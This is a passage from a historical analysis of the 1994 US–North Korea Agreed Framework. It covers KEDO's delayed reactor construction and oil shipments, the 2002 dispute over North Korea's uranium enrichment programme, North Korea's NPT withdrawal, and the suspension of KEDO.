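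These totals overstate what the freeze prevented, because the fuel unloaded in 1994 was still in the country when the freeze ended. Excluding that fuel, and assuming 5 kilograms of plutonium per weapon, the freeze prevented between 6 and about 120 weapons. The number depends mostly on whether North Korea could have completed two large reactors during the worst economic crisis in its history. It had built its small reactor largely by itself, but in better economic times. Finishing just the 50-megawatt reactor would have added more than 30 weapons.

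## Building the reactors and shipping the oil, 1995–2002

North Korea had a month to freeze its plutonium plants and met the deadline. KEDO, which was to supply oil and two reactors in return, took much longer. It delivered nearly all the oil it owed up to 2002, though often months late. It was still pouring foundations for the first reactor about a year before both were due to be finished.

### A consortium that could not tax its members

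The United States, Japan and South Korea founded KEDO on 9 March 1995. Under its charter, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* (1995), each of the three had a seat on the executive board and could block its decisions, which required consensus. Each member contributed "such funds as it deems appropriate", subject to its own budget laws, and could leave on 90 days' notice. KEDO could therefore sign a binding contract to build reactors but could not make its members pay for them. The European Union's atomic energy community joined the board in 1997.

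The charter also called the reactor the "Korean standard nuclear plant model", which North Korea had not accepted. On 25 March North Korea said it would restart its nuclear programme unless it had a contract by 21 April, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)*. In June the United States and North Korea compromised on the wording. Their joint statement described two reactors of American origin, each with two coolant loops and a capacity of about 1,000 megawatts, and did not mention South Korea. Gallucci then told reporters that this accurately described two South Korean reactors, Ulchin 3 and 4.

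KEDO and North Korea signed the supply agreement on 15 December 1995, eight months later than planned. The White House's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) summarises the terms. KEDO would deliver two complete plants, with their first load of fuel, a training simulator and two years' spare parts. North Korea would give KEDO's staff unimpeded access to the site and let them set up their own communications. It promised not to reprocess the fuel and to let KEDO send the used fuel abroad on request.

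North Korea was to repay the cost of each reactor without interest over 20 years, including a three-year grace period. It could pay in cash or goods, in equal instalments every six months. At the project's later budget of $4.6 billion, it would have owed about $270 million a year, or 13 per cent of its foreign trade in 1994. Either side could impose penalties for late payment, and a 1997 protocol covered non-payment. But North Korea had not even paid Moscow for its $1.75 million site survey, so the lenders had little reason to expect all their money back.

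The supply agreement left many details to later protocols, most of which were late:

| Protocol | Planned | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Site access; labour and services; non-payment | 1996 | 1997 |
| Training | 1996 | 2000 |
| Quality assurance and warranties | 1996 | 2001 |
| Delivery schedule | 1997 | Not on KEDO's list of protocols |

The missing schedule mattered most, because without agreed dates for the reactors there were none for inspections or dismantling either.

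### Who paid

The State Department estimated in December 1994 that the reactors would cost about $4 billion. KEDO's board raised the figure to $5.18 billion in November 1997, but the budget had fallen to $4.6 billion by December 1999. That month KEDO signed its main construction contract with KEPCO, the South Korean electricity company, at a base price of $4.182 billion, according to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*.

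South Korea agreed to pay 70 per cent of the actual cost, Japan the equivalent of $1 billion and the European Union $75 million. That left about $300 million of the $4.6 billion budget unpledged. South Korea and Japan lent KEDO their shares and also covered the interest, which came to about $60 million by the end of 2001.

The United States promised only to seek money from Congress for the oil and KEDO's other needs. It had expected to contribute $20–30 million a year, but *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin 2005) shows that its payments rose from $25 million in 1997 to $65 million in 1999 and $90.5 million in 2002. They totaled $405 million by 2003. By July 1999 the United States had supplied almost two-thirds of the money KEDO had available for oil.

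KEDO had spent $1.56 billion on the reactors when the project ended, and South Korea had paid $1.13 billion of that. (Lawrence says America's allies invested nearly $2 billion, which is closer to the total including American contributions.) KEDO had spent about $745 million by the end of 2001, so it spent roughly half the money in the project's last years, when the agreement was about to collapse or already had.

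### Progress year by year

The table combines figures from KEDO, NTI and GAO. Each oil year ended on 21 October. KEDO owed 150,000 tons for the first year and 500,000 tons for each year after that.

| Year | Reactors | Oil for that year | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Supply agreement, due in April, signed in December | Delivered on time | Dispute over the South Korean design |
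| 1996 | KEDO approves the start of site work, then suspends it | Delivered on time | North Korean submarine in southern waters |
| 1997 | Ground broken at Kumho on 19 August | Completed January 1998 | Late protocols; KEDO in debt |
| 1998 | Site preparation only | Completed February 1999 | Cost-sharing talks; missile launch; Congress |
| 1999 | Main contract signed in December | About 500,000 tons | Legal and financial negotiations |
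| 2000 | Contract takes effect in February | Completed February 2001 | High oil prices; wage dispute |
| 2001 | Construction permit and excavation in September | Completed February 2002 | Wage dispute; change of turbine supplier |
| 2002 | First concrete on 7 August | Suspended from December | Collapse of the agreement |

By 2002, the first reactor was not expected before 2008. Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* put the project about seven years behind schedule, which would have meant finishing both reactors in about 2010.

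### Why the reactors were late

Most of the delay came before real construction began. The main contract took effect five years and three months after the Agreed Framework was signed. If KEDO needed eight years from that point to finish one reactor, the original 2003 target left no room for delay, because the contract would have had to take effect by 1995.

A North Korean submarine entered South Korean waters on 18 September 1996, a week after KEDO had approved the start of work at the site. South Korea wanted an apology before it would let the project continue. In November North Korea threatened to end its nuclear freeze if KEDO did not resume work. KEDO broke ground in August 1997 at Kumho, near Sinpo, in the area Soviet geologists had surveyed.

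North Korea launched a missile over Japan on 31 August 1998. According to a 1999 lecture published by ICAS, a Korean-American research institute, KEDO's backers were due to sign their cost-sharing resolution that day. Japan responded by suspending its $1 billion contribution. It lifted the suspension on 17 October, and KEDO's board adopted the resolution on 9 November, ten weeks late.

KEDO did not sign the main contract until December 1999, a delay its officials later blamed on the launch and on complex legal and financial problems. The launch clearly made it harder for Japanese politicians to vote for the money. But the contract came four years after the supply agreement and more than a year after the members had agreed how to share the cost. Money and contract terms therefore explain more of the delay than the two military incidents do.

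Another problem was that the plant's suppliers might be sued if an accident harmed people in several countries. The supply agreement required North Korea to make the plant's operator solely liable and to indemnify KEDO before any fuel arrived. But KEDO did not send North Korea a draft liability protocol until October 2001, according to KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002), and the report does not list one among the protocols KEDO concluded. General Electric, which had supplied the turbines for the South Korean plant KEDO was copying, refused to take part, probably because of this risk. KEDO had to replace it with a Japanese consortium, Hitachi and Toshiba.

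North Korea started the labour dispute because it wanted higher wages for its workers at the site. In April 2000 it withdrew about half of the 185 employed there. KEPCO brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan and had to build extra housing for them. KEDO says this kept the most urgent work on schedule, so by the end of 2001 the dispute had probably raised costs more than it had delayed construction. It would have become serious later, since KEDO expected to need up to 4,000 North Koreans at the peak of construction.

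Inspections were likely to cause the next long delay. The key nuclear components would be ready by the end of 2003, but KEDO could not deliver them until North Korea had satisfied the inspectors. The IAEA expected to need three to five years to check North Korea's past plutonium production, even with full co-operation. Nuclear Engineering International reported that this would hold up deliveries until 2004–2006. The finished components would stay in South Korea in the meantime, and for longer if North Korea kept waiting.

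KEDO and the United States therefore urged North Korea to let the inspectors start early. The practical argument for this was good, but the agreement did not clearly require an early start. North Korea had little reason to give up a bargaining asset early for a project already years behind. The American delegate raised the matter again at the ceremony for pouring the first concrete.

### The oil shipments

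The oil was a substantial benefit. A consultant to KEDO estimated that 500,000 tons was 45 per cent of the heavy fuel oil North Korea needed in 1996. By the end of 2001 KEDO had delivered about 3.1 million tons, about 46,000 tons less than it owed by then.

North Korea complained mainly that it could not plan around the deliveries. GAO found that KEDO sent no oil in some months but delivered 103,500 tons in October 1996 alone, more than a fifth of the year's total. The ports could not unload that much quickly, and KEDO paid about $3 million for ships to wait. In February 1999, KEDO gave North Korea a provisional delivery schedule for the first time, but warned that the schedule depended on foreign parliaments approving the money.

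Oil deliveries usually fell behind because KEDO was short of cash. GAO reported in 1997 that KEDO owed $46 million on 1 May, including $19 million borrowed against a fund Japan had provided as collateral. By mid-May it had delivered only 85,000 of the 500,000 tons due by October. At one point, according to NS Energy, the United States offered to pay the full $47 million needed to complete a year's shipments because Japan and South Korea could not agree on how to share the cost.

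Prices then rose. KEDO paid about $97 a ton for the 1998 oil, including shipping and other charges, and about $162 a ton in 2001. It owed the oil until the first reactor was complete, so each year of delay at Kumho added about $81 million to the oil bill at 2001 prices. The United States paid most of that bill and therefore had a strong financial interest in avoiding delays, but the construction schedule depended mainly on South Korean and Japanese money. The Congressional Research Service (2001) gives the rising cost of oil as one reason the Clinton administration considered replacing one of the reactors with a conventional power station.

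Critics in Congress also suspected that North Korea was misusing the oil. The original plan was to burn all of it at one power station, Sonbong, but that plant ran at about 40 per cent of capacity. The United States agreed to add six plants, most of which burned mainly coal. KEDO installed meters in all seven but did not monitor the storage tanks or the trains and pipelines that carried the oil inland.

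In January 1999 the meters at Sonbong failed because of the poor local power supply. During the 14 weeks before KEDO repaired them, North Korea reported burning 62 per cent more oil than in the previous six months. Its reported use fell almost to the old level as soon as the meters worked again. The excess was roughly 46,000 tons, or 9 per cent of a year's deliveries. North Korean officials said hydroelectric power had been short that winter and some oil had leaked from an open pit. GAO found no similar increase in the three previous winters.

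This is the worst case GAO described, and it looks suspicious. But the State Department thought North Korea had used perhaps 5 per cent of the oil for unauthorised purposes, and neither KEDO nor its contractor found signs of tampering with the meters. Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the U.S. House committee that had requested GAO's study, told a House hearing that the fuel aid "has not been effectively monitored". His criticism was fair about storage and transport but too harsh about the power stations. At Sonbong and Pukchang, which used 71 per cent of the oil in 1998, the meters had worked for nearly the whole year.

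### New conditions from Congress

In September 1998, after the missile launch and reports of a secret underground nuclear site, Congress cut $35 million from the budget for oil. It restored the money in October but set conditions for releasing it in two stages. The conditions for the first stage, from March 1999, included progress in talks between the two Koreas and action to stop North Korea developing and exporting ballistic missiles. The second stage, from June, also required Washington to ease concerns about underground sites and make considerable progress in reducing the missile threat.

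From then until the funding stopped, the president had to certify progress in both nuclear and missile negotiations before paying KEDO. Since the Agreed Framework did not cover missiles, Congress was in effect asking North Korea to do more for oil it had already been promised, although members could reasonably answer that they had never voted for the original agreement. The conditions mainly made payment uncertain each year, which made it harder for KEDO to promise delivery dates. They did not reduce the amount Congress provided, which doubled in 1998 and kept growing.

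### What North Korea delivered

North Korea kept its plutonium plants shut until December 2002. The IAEA kept two to four inspectors at Yongbyon, the first time it had tried continuous monitoring anywhere. Lawrence says that North Korea effectively gave up more than 98 per cent of its emerging plutonium complex. The two unfinished reactors, which accounted for almost exactly that share of planned reactor capacity, decayed beyond use. The small reactor survived and could restart.

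North Korea also let Americans pack, or "can," its used fuel in sealed containers, which slowed the fuel's corrosion and made the rods easier to guard. The US Department of Energy first expected cleaning the pond and canning the fuel to cost $10.2 million, but by April 1997 it had received $25.8 million for the work.

The engineers found algae in the water and about an inch of sludge on the bottom of the storage pool. It took them eight months to get money and permission to enter the country, and by then the sludge was up to six inches deep. They then had to bring in over 200 tons of equipment through Beijing. They began canning the roughly 8,000 rods in April 1996, lost two months after the submarine incident, and had packed three-quarters of them a year later. They finished in 2000, with all the fuel still at Yongbyon.

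North Korea opened Kumchangri, the underground site that had worried Congress, to American inspectors in return for food. In May 1999 they found a large, unfinished network of empty tunnels, with no reactor or reprocessing plant and no suitable space for either. They returned a year later and found much the same. The visits went beyond what the Agreed Framework clearly required at that stage, but they were expensive. American food aid rose from 200,000 tons in fiscal year 1998 to 695,000 in 1999, though some of the increase may have been a response to the famine.

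### Sanctions, the Perry review and missiles

In January 1995, the deadline for reducing barriers to trade and investment, the United States lifted its ban on telephone links with North Korea and eased a few other restrictions. It then refused to go further without progress on other matters, such as the return of the remains of American soldiers from the Korean War, and did not lift most of its trade restrictions until June 2000. The two sides had also drafted an agreement in December 1994 to exchange liaison offices, the lowest level of diplomatic representation, but neither ever opened one.

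The change followed a policy review by William Perry, the former defense secretary, whom Clinton had appointed in 1998 under pressure from Congress. Perry visited Pyongyang in May 1999 and published his conclusions that October. He advised keeping the Agreed Framework, because without it North Korea could quickly start producing plutonium again. He also recommended that Washington offer to move step by step towards normal relations if North Korea gave up nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and that the United States and its allies contain North Korea if it refused.

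Perry was trying to extend the bargain to cover missiles, which kept disrupting it, but many Republicans thought the bargain itself was a mistake. At a House hearing on Perry's review, recorded in *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea I*, the chairman complained that North Korea had deployed three new types of missile since 1993 and might still be pursuing a nuclear programme.

The missile talks came closest to success in October 2000, when a senior North Korean general visited Clinton in Washington and the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, went to Pyongyang. Kim Jong Il offered to stop exporting missiles and to stop testing and making long-range ones. In return he wanted other countries to launch North Korea's satellites and to compensate it in some form other than cash. The two sides had not agreed on how to verify a ban or what to do about missiles North Korea already had. The Agreed Framework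 had put off similarly large questions. Clinton considered going to Pyongyang to settle the missile issues himself, but ran out of time before leaving office in January 2001.

The next month North Korea warned that it would abandon the Agreed Framework if President George W. Bush adopted a different policy. Bush's administration said it would honour the agreement as long as North Korea did, though it abolished the co-ordinator's post that Perry had held. Work at Kumho sped up. According to KEDO, training was due to start in June 2002 for the first 129 of the 529 North Koreans who would run the plant. KEDO poured the first concrete in August.

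## The collapse of 2002–2003 and the dispute over who broke the agreement

Five months after KEDO began pouring concrete at Kumho, oil deliveries had stopped, the inspectors had left Yongbyon and North Korea had announced that it was leaving the NPT. The collapse began when the United States accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. The accusation was broadly right, though American officials made the programme sound closer to producing a bomb than it was. North Korea, for its part, could point to American promises that had been kept late or not at all.

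### A colder policy in Washington

George W. Bush's administration was divided over North Korea from the start. On 6 March 2001 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, said the administration would "pick up where President Clinton left off". The next day Bush met the South Korean president, Kim Dae-jung, who had made better relations with the North his main policy. Bush openly doubted that North Korea was keeping its agreements, and Powell had to back down. Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, calls this a humiliating rebuke to Kim.

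Bush finished his policy review that June and offered talks on missiles, conventional forces and "improved implementation" of the Agreed Framework. North Korea replied that the two sides should discuss compensation for the electricity it was losing because the reactors were late, according to NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*. Powell kept trying to arrange talks. An Arms Control Association review of a memoir by his envoy Charles Pritchard concludes that Powell was acting without White House clearance.

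On 29 January 2002, Bush named North Korea, with Iran and Iraq, as part of an "axis of evil". A leaked Pentagon review then listed it among the countries against which the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons. In March, Bush refused to certify that North Korea was complying with the Agreed Framework but waived the certification requirement so that KEDO could still get its money (Kerr, 2002, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*).

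That summer, US intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea had a covert enrichment programme. Powell knew this when he met the North Korean foreign minister on 31 July, and later said he had still wanted to move forward. In late August, Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, told the Americans he was about to visit Pyongyang. He went on 17 September, and a week later Washington announced that James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, would go too.

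The journalist Selig Harrison thinks the two visits were connected. In *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005), he argues that the administration raised the uranium issue to scare Japan and South Korea out of their reconciliation with the North. Pollack also thinks Washington feared losing control of events. Their evidence is mostly the timing. The intelligence finding was only a few months old, so Washington might well have confronted North Korea that autumn anyway, though Koizumi's trip may explain the hurry.

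### What Kang Sok-ju admitted

Kelly visited Pyongyang from 3 to 5 October 2002 with instructions that left him no room to negotiate. He told a vice foreign minister, Kim Gye-gwan, that the United States knew about the enrichment programme and that North Korea had to dismantle it before any further talks. He showed no evidence. Kim angrily denied everything, and senior North Korean officials then stayed up all night deciding how to respond.

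Kang Sok-ju, who had signed the Agreed Framework, gave North Korea's answer the next day. Kelly said Kang made it "quite clear" that the enrichment programme was going ahead and that North Korea considered the 1994 agreement "nullified". According to North Korea, Kang said only that his country was entitled to have nuclear weapons, and even more powerful weapons, to defend itself against the United States.

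The most credible account comes from David Straub, a State Department official who was in Kelly's delegation. In *North Korea Has Uranium Enrichment Program*, a letter to a Korean newspaper, Straub (2010) accepted that Kang never said "yes", but thought Kang's statements "clearly seemed intended" to make the Americans believe the programme existed. This fits what North Korean officials said afterwards. In November they told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that they would neither confirm nor deny whether the programme was older than Bush's presidency. In 2004 a general told Harrison that keeping the world guessing "strengthens our deterrent posture".

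Kang also proposed a settlement, which his foreign ministry published on 25 October. North Korea would deal with American concerns if the United States recognised its sovereignty, signed a non-aggression treaty and did not hinder its economic development. The offer did not mention money. Kelly had already said that North Korea must first dismantle the programme, and Powell ruled out negotiating over it.

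### From the oil cut-off to the withdrawal

The State Department announced the results of Kelly's visit on 16 October, a few hours after Bush signed the congressional resolution on Iraq. American officials then argued in the newspapers about whether the Agreed Framework was dead. A tanker carrying 47,000 tons of oil to North Korea slowed down while KEDO's members deliberated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002).

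On 14 November KEDO's board let the tanker deliver its cargo but suspended all shipments from December. KEDO (2002) said future shipments would depend on North Korea's "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the enrichment programme completely. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute criticised the decision in an essay, *Tactically Smart, Strategically Stupid*.

The criticism in his title was justified. The used fuel at Yongbyon was in sealed cans monitored by inspectors, and Kerr reported that North Korea could turn it into about six bombs within six months. The CIA did not expect an enrichment plant to produce anything before the middle of the decade. Washington stopped the oil over a plant that did not yet work, which gave North Korea a reason to restart its operable plants at Yongbyon.

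North Korea declared the agreement dead a week later. It then undid the freeze in less than a month:

- On 12 December it said it would restart its reactor and resume building the two larger ones.
- On 13 December it asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras.
- Between 21 and 24 December it removed or disabled them itself.
- On 27 December it said it would expel the inspectors, who reported that 2,000 fresh fuel rods were already in the reactor.
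- On 31 December the inspectors left.
- On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT.

North Korea said it needed the electricity, but its one finished reactor could replace only about a fiftieth of the oil it had lost. Pollack thinks the speed of the restart suggests careful planning.

### The agreement clause by clause

Each government said the other had broken the agreement first. The table shows the status of each promise in October 2002, before the oil deliveries stopped. Clause numbers follow the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). "Breach" here means a broken promise, since the document was not legally binding.

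| Clause | Promise | Position in October 2002 | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| I.1 | US: arrange two reactors by a target date of 2003 | First foundation begun; first reactor due in 2008 at the earliest | Serious delay |
| I.2 | US: supply 500,000 tons of oil a year | Nearly all delivered, often late | Kept, with delays |
| I.3 | North Korea: freeze its plutonium plants and co-operate fully with monitoring | Plants shut; some monitoring refused | Freeze kept, co-operation incomplete |
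| I.3 | North Korea: dismantle the plants | Not started | Not yet due |
| II.1 | Both: reduce trade barriers by January 1995 | US eased a few in 1995 and most in 2000 | Long delay, arguably a breach |
| II.2 | Both: open liaison offices | None opened | No deadline |
| II.3 | Both: exchange ambassadors as relations improve | None exchanged | Not yet due |
| III.1 | US: give formal assurances against nuclear threats or attack | General promise of no "hostile intent" in 2000; North Korea on a list of possible nuclear targets in 2002 | Arguably a breach |
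| III.2 | North Korea: take steps to implement the 1991 declaration with the South | Secretly seeking enrichment | Breach |
| III.3 | North Korea: hold talks with the South | Refused in 1995; summit in 2000 | Kept late |
| IV.1 | North Korea: stay in the NPT | Still a member | Kept, if the enrichment was not for weapons |
| IV.2 | North Korea: allow routine inspections outside the freeze | Agreed in January 1996 | Kept |
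| IV.3 | North Korea: comply fully with its safeguards agreement | Not started; trigger about three years away | Not yet due |

The two biggest complaints were about obligations that were not strictly overdue. In August 2002 Washington asked for immediate inspections, which North Korea did not yet have to allow. North Korea wanted compensation for the delayed reactors, but 2003 was only a target, and the United States had promised to "make arrangements" for the reactors rather than to finish them by a fixed date.

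Trade was different because the January 1995 deadline was firm. The United States could argue that its few early concessions met it, since the text did not specify how far barriers had to fall. North Korea had good reason to expect more. Even after Washington promised in September 1999 to lift sanctions in return for a pause in missile tests, it was "slow to carry out" the pledge, according to an article published by the Arms Control Association.

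North Korea had less reason to complain about the liaison offices. Pollack says Clinton's officials wanted them more than the North Koreans did, and that North Korea repeatedly blocked proposals for a regular American presence in Pyongyang.

North Korea also obstructed the monitoring, though this got less attention than the uranium. It would not let the IAEA install devices in its nuclear waste tanks or measure the plutonium in its used fuel. According to NTI, the agency reported in March 1999 that vital parts of the unfinished 50-megawatt reactor had been missing since 1994. North Korea could have used them in another reactor, although nobody found one.

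### How an unnamed technology was covered

The freeze covered only the plutonium plants, so North Korea could comply with it and still look for another way to make bomb material. Clause III.2 closed this gap through the 1991 declaration, which banned all enrichment plants, even those making reactor fuel. Harrison, who thought Washington had greatly exaggerated the enrichment programme, accepted that North Korea had violated the declaration and so "technically" the Agreed Framework.

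North Korea could have argued in its defence that it had promised only to "consistently take steps" to implement the declaration. The declaration also banned reprocessing plants, yet the United States had agreed that North Korea could keep its existing one, sealed, for years, so the clause cannot have required full compliance at once. But letting North Korea dismantle an old plant slowly is very different from letting it start a new one. In October 2002 North Korea instead said that American hostility had made the declaration "a dead document", and it said so only after the Americans had confronted it.

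Whether North Korea breached the NPT, which it had promised not to leave, is less clear, because the treaty allows enrichment for civilian reactors under inspection. North Korea was in breach as soon as it sought foreign help if it wanted the uranium for bombs, but not if it wanted reactor fuel.

KEDO's November statement also accused North Korea of violating its safeguards agreement. This was the weakest charge, at least on the evidence then public. Pollack points out that North Korea had no working enrichment plant to declare, and the Agreed Framework had postponed full compliance.

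### How far the programme had got

North Korea's main supplier was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology to several countries. According to the Belfer Center's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*, the network provided about 24 centrifuges, blueprints, special oils and a flow meter, as well as visits to Khan's secret plants. A Russian trader also supplied North Korea with 150 tons of high-strength aluminium tubes, a material for centrifuge casings.

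The Congressional Research Service (2003) dates the start of the programme to some time after 1995 and notes that North Korea supplied missiles to Pakistan in the late 1990s. Many people assumed that the two countries had swapped missiles for centrifuges, but Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, said his country had paid for the missiles in cash.

In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun looking for centrifuge materials "in large quantities" the year before. The agency also said North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The claim about materials was well founded. The most important evidence for the claim about the plant was the purchases of tubes, according to Nautilus Institute's *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*. American officials also used aluminium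 tubes as evidence of an Iraqi centrifuge programme that turned out not to exist.

A rough calculation shows how big the difference was between what North Korea had bought and what the CIA expected. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that 1,300 good centrifuges, each providing 3 SWU a year, would need three years to make the 60 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a simple bomb. That comes to:

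1,300 × 3 × 3 = 11,700 SWU, or 195 SWU per kilogram

Khan's 24 centrifuges were samples to copy. At about 72 SWU a year, they would have taken roughly 160 years to make enough uranium for that bomb. A more advanced design needs a little under half as much uranium, so making two such bombs a year would take just under 60 kilograms and a plant with up to 3,900 centrifuges. To build that many from 24 samples and some tubes, North Korea would also have needed motors, bearings, special steel and a good deal of practice.

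Harrison's 2005 article relied heavily on these difficulties. He argued that most of the evidence concerned attempted purchases, several of which other governments had blocked. He also argued that North Korea's electricity supply was too unreliable to run thousands of centrifuges for years, and that the country could not even build engines for its own fighter aircraft. He thought North Korea might have settled for making reactor fuel or for a small pilot plant, or might have had no coherent programme.

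Mitchell Reiss and Robert Gallucci answered him in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*, under the heading "Dead to Rights". According to Talking Points Memo, a political news site, they rejected nearly every point he made and particularly criticized his technical arguments. Gallucci had negotiated the Agreed Framework and Reiss had recently left a senior post in Bush's State Department, so party loyalty does not explain their agreement. In *Going Critical*, a book excerpted by the Center for American Progress, Gallucci and two other former officials had called secret enrichment "utterly incompatible" with the 1994 agreement, even though the freeze at Yongbyon had held.

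For a few years Harrison seemed to be winning the argument. In February 2007 an intelligence official, Joseph DeTrani, told the Senate that the United States had become less sure about the programme (KPBS, *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea*, 2007). But the doubts were narrower than some headlines suggested. That August, the intelligence agencies reported that they still had "high confidence" that North Korea had tried to acquire an enrichment capability, which they thought was for weapons. They had only "moderate confidence" that the effort was continuing, and did not know how far it had got.

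In November 2010 North Korea showed a new plant at Yongbyon to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. He had expected a few dozen early centrifuges. In *What I Found in North Korea*, he says he was "amazed" by the plant's scale and sophistication. His hosts claimed to have built it since April 2009, but he thought this was "not credible" because the materials are so hard to get and the centrifuges so hard to run together.

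*What I found in Yongbyon and Why It Matters* (Hecker, 2011) gives the plant's capacity as 8,000 SWU a year, at 4 SWU per centrifuge, which implies 2,000 centrifuges. At 195 SWU per kilogram, they could make about 41 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. The Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* gives a similar estimate of up to 40 kilograms, which it describes as enough for one or two weapons.

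So Harrison was wrong to doubt that North Korea could build a serious plant, and Reiss and Gallucci were right that the programme was real. The CIA's timetable still looks too fast. The only plant anyone outside North Korea had seen appeared about five years after the CIA's mid-decade date and was roughly two-thirds the size needed for two bombs a year. At the low end of its range, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2012) estimated that North Korea had made almost no weapons-grade uranium by the end of 2011, though a second, hidden plant would have raised that figure.

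The 2010 plant cannot show how far the programme had got by 2002, because North Korea had eight more years to work on it. For most of that time, there were no inspectors in the country and no agreement that North Korea risked losing.

The plant also does not show what the programme was originally for. Pollack and Harrison both suggest that North Korea might have wanted to make its own fuel for KEDO's two reactors, because KEDO had promised only the first load and help in finding a supplier afterwards. The plant Hecker saw could make 2 tons of fuel a year, which suited the small reactor North Korea was then building. KEDO's reactors would have needed about 40 tons a year together. A programme meant to fuel them would have had to be far larger, and North Korea had no need to keep it secret from the reactors' suppliers.

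### Bad faith or broken promises?

The case that North Korea acted in bad faith depends mainly on dates. North Korea was seeking centrifuges by the late 1990s, when the oil was arriving and Clinton was trying to improve relations, so it cannot have been reacting to the "axis of evil" speech. Kelly made this point to Kang and got no answer. The agreement also suited a government that wanted to cheat, because North Korea could keep inspectors away from undeclared sites until the reactors were well advanced.

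According to NTI, an intelligence report written for Clinton in March 1995 predicted that North Korea would allow the dismantling of its plutonium plants only if it had secretly developed another source of bomb material. On that view, the United States and its allies would pay for two reactors and end up facing a uranium bomb.

This may be what Kim Jong Il intended, but the dates also fit a more cautious plan. A government that doubted American promises might have bought a few centrifuges as insurance and expanded the programme only if the deal went badly. The large purchases began in 2001, when the reactors were years behind and Bush had just taken office. North Korea would still have broken its promise, but it might have been willing to trade the programme away.

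The main American failure was giving North Korea so little in return for eight years of restraint. North Korea had received oil, the start of one reactor's foundation and a partial easing of sanctions. It had caused only part of the delay in building the reactors. The two countries still had no diplomatic relations, and the American government now listed North Korea as a possible nuclear target.

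Some American officials also wanted the agreement to fail. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later called the uranium intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". The administration showed North Korea no evidence and turned down its offer to negotiate. Clinton had handled a similar suspicion in 1999 by bargaining for a visit to the tunnels at Kumchangri, where inspectors found nothing nuclear. Bush could have tried the same, though it might have failed because an enrichment programme is much easier to hide than a reactor. The IAEA had invited North Korea to talks on 18 October and later asked it to clarify the reports of enrichment. According to the IAEA (2002), North Korea's reply of 2 December addressed neither request.

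North Korea's breach was more serious than anything the United States had done by October 2002, because it threatened the purpose of the whole agreement, while late oil deliveries and sanctions did not. But the breach was at an early stage, and the United States had time to deal with it while the freeze continued. The Bush administration instead chose to end the arrangement without a replacement.

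### Leaving the treaty on one day's notice

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but on 10 January 2003 North Korea's UN ambassador, Pak Gil-yon, said his country's withdrawal would take effect the next day, according to UN News (2003).

By North Korea's reasoning, it had already served all but one day of its notice, because it had suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. Its 2003 announcement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, quoted the 1993 joint statement with the United States, which let North Korea decide how long the suspension would last. The announcement declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal.

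The argument is weak. Article X does not provide for pausing a notice. The joint statement was between two governments, but a withdrawing state must notify every member and the Security Council. It must also explain the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. In 1993 North Korea cited a dispute over inspections and a military exercise that had since ended, while in 2003 it complained about Bush's policies. It had also promised in the Agreed Framework to "remain a party" to the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had been one day from withdrawal for almost ten years.

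If North Korea needed to give new notice, and its January statement counts as that notice, it left on 10 April 2003, so the missing three months stopped mattering long ago. The other members still haven't settled whether a state can leave while it is in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the treaty has no court or committee that could decide this. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council on 12 February 2003, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, but the treaty's members have never agreed on North Korea's status.

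The number of treaty members depends on whether North Korea is still one. The United Nations (2026) counts 191. The 193 UN member states, plus the Holy See and Palestine, which have also joined the treaty, make 195. Subtracting the four that never joined (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan) leaves 191, so the UN must still be counting North Korea. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty Heading Toward Its Twilight Years?* lists North Korea among the countries outside the treaty. In May 2026, during the treaty's review conference, North Korea's UN envoy repeated that his country was not bound by it (AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026)).

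If North Korea is still a member of the treaty, its nuclear weapons violate Article II and it must still allow IAEA inspections. If it has left, the legal case against its weapons relies mainly on Security Council resolutions. Governments that want it to disarm probably prefer to leave the question open, because accepting the withdrawal would mean conceding that a member can break the rules, leave and keep what it has made.

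Twelve days after the announcement, North Korea's state news agency, KCNA (2003), published a "detailed report" giving the country's own explanation. It said that North Korea had joined the treaty in 1985 to remove the American nuclear threat and to solve its energy problem. The energy motive fits the Soviet reactor deal. The security motive is harder to check, but North Korea had linked the treaty to its security since at least 1990.

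### The end of KEDO

KEDO kept building the reactors for most of 2003, after North Korea had expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. Washington wanted to cancel the project but South Korea resisted, so KEDO's board compromised by suspending construction for a year from 1 December 2003. A State Department spokesperson had already said there was "no future for the project". In November 2004 the board extended the suspension for another year.

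This disagreement offers some support for Christopher Lawrence's idea that expensive reactors commit the countries that pay for them. South Korea had put over a billion dollars into Kumho and held on the longest, though it also had a broader policy of reconciliation to protect. The United States, whose promises mattered most to North Korea, had paid mostly for oil and so had nothing to lose at the site.

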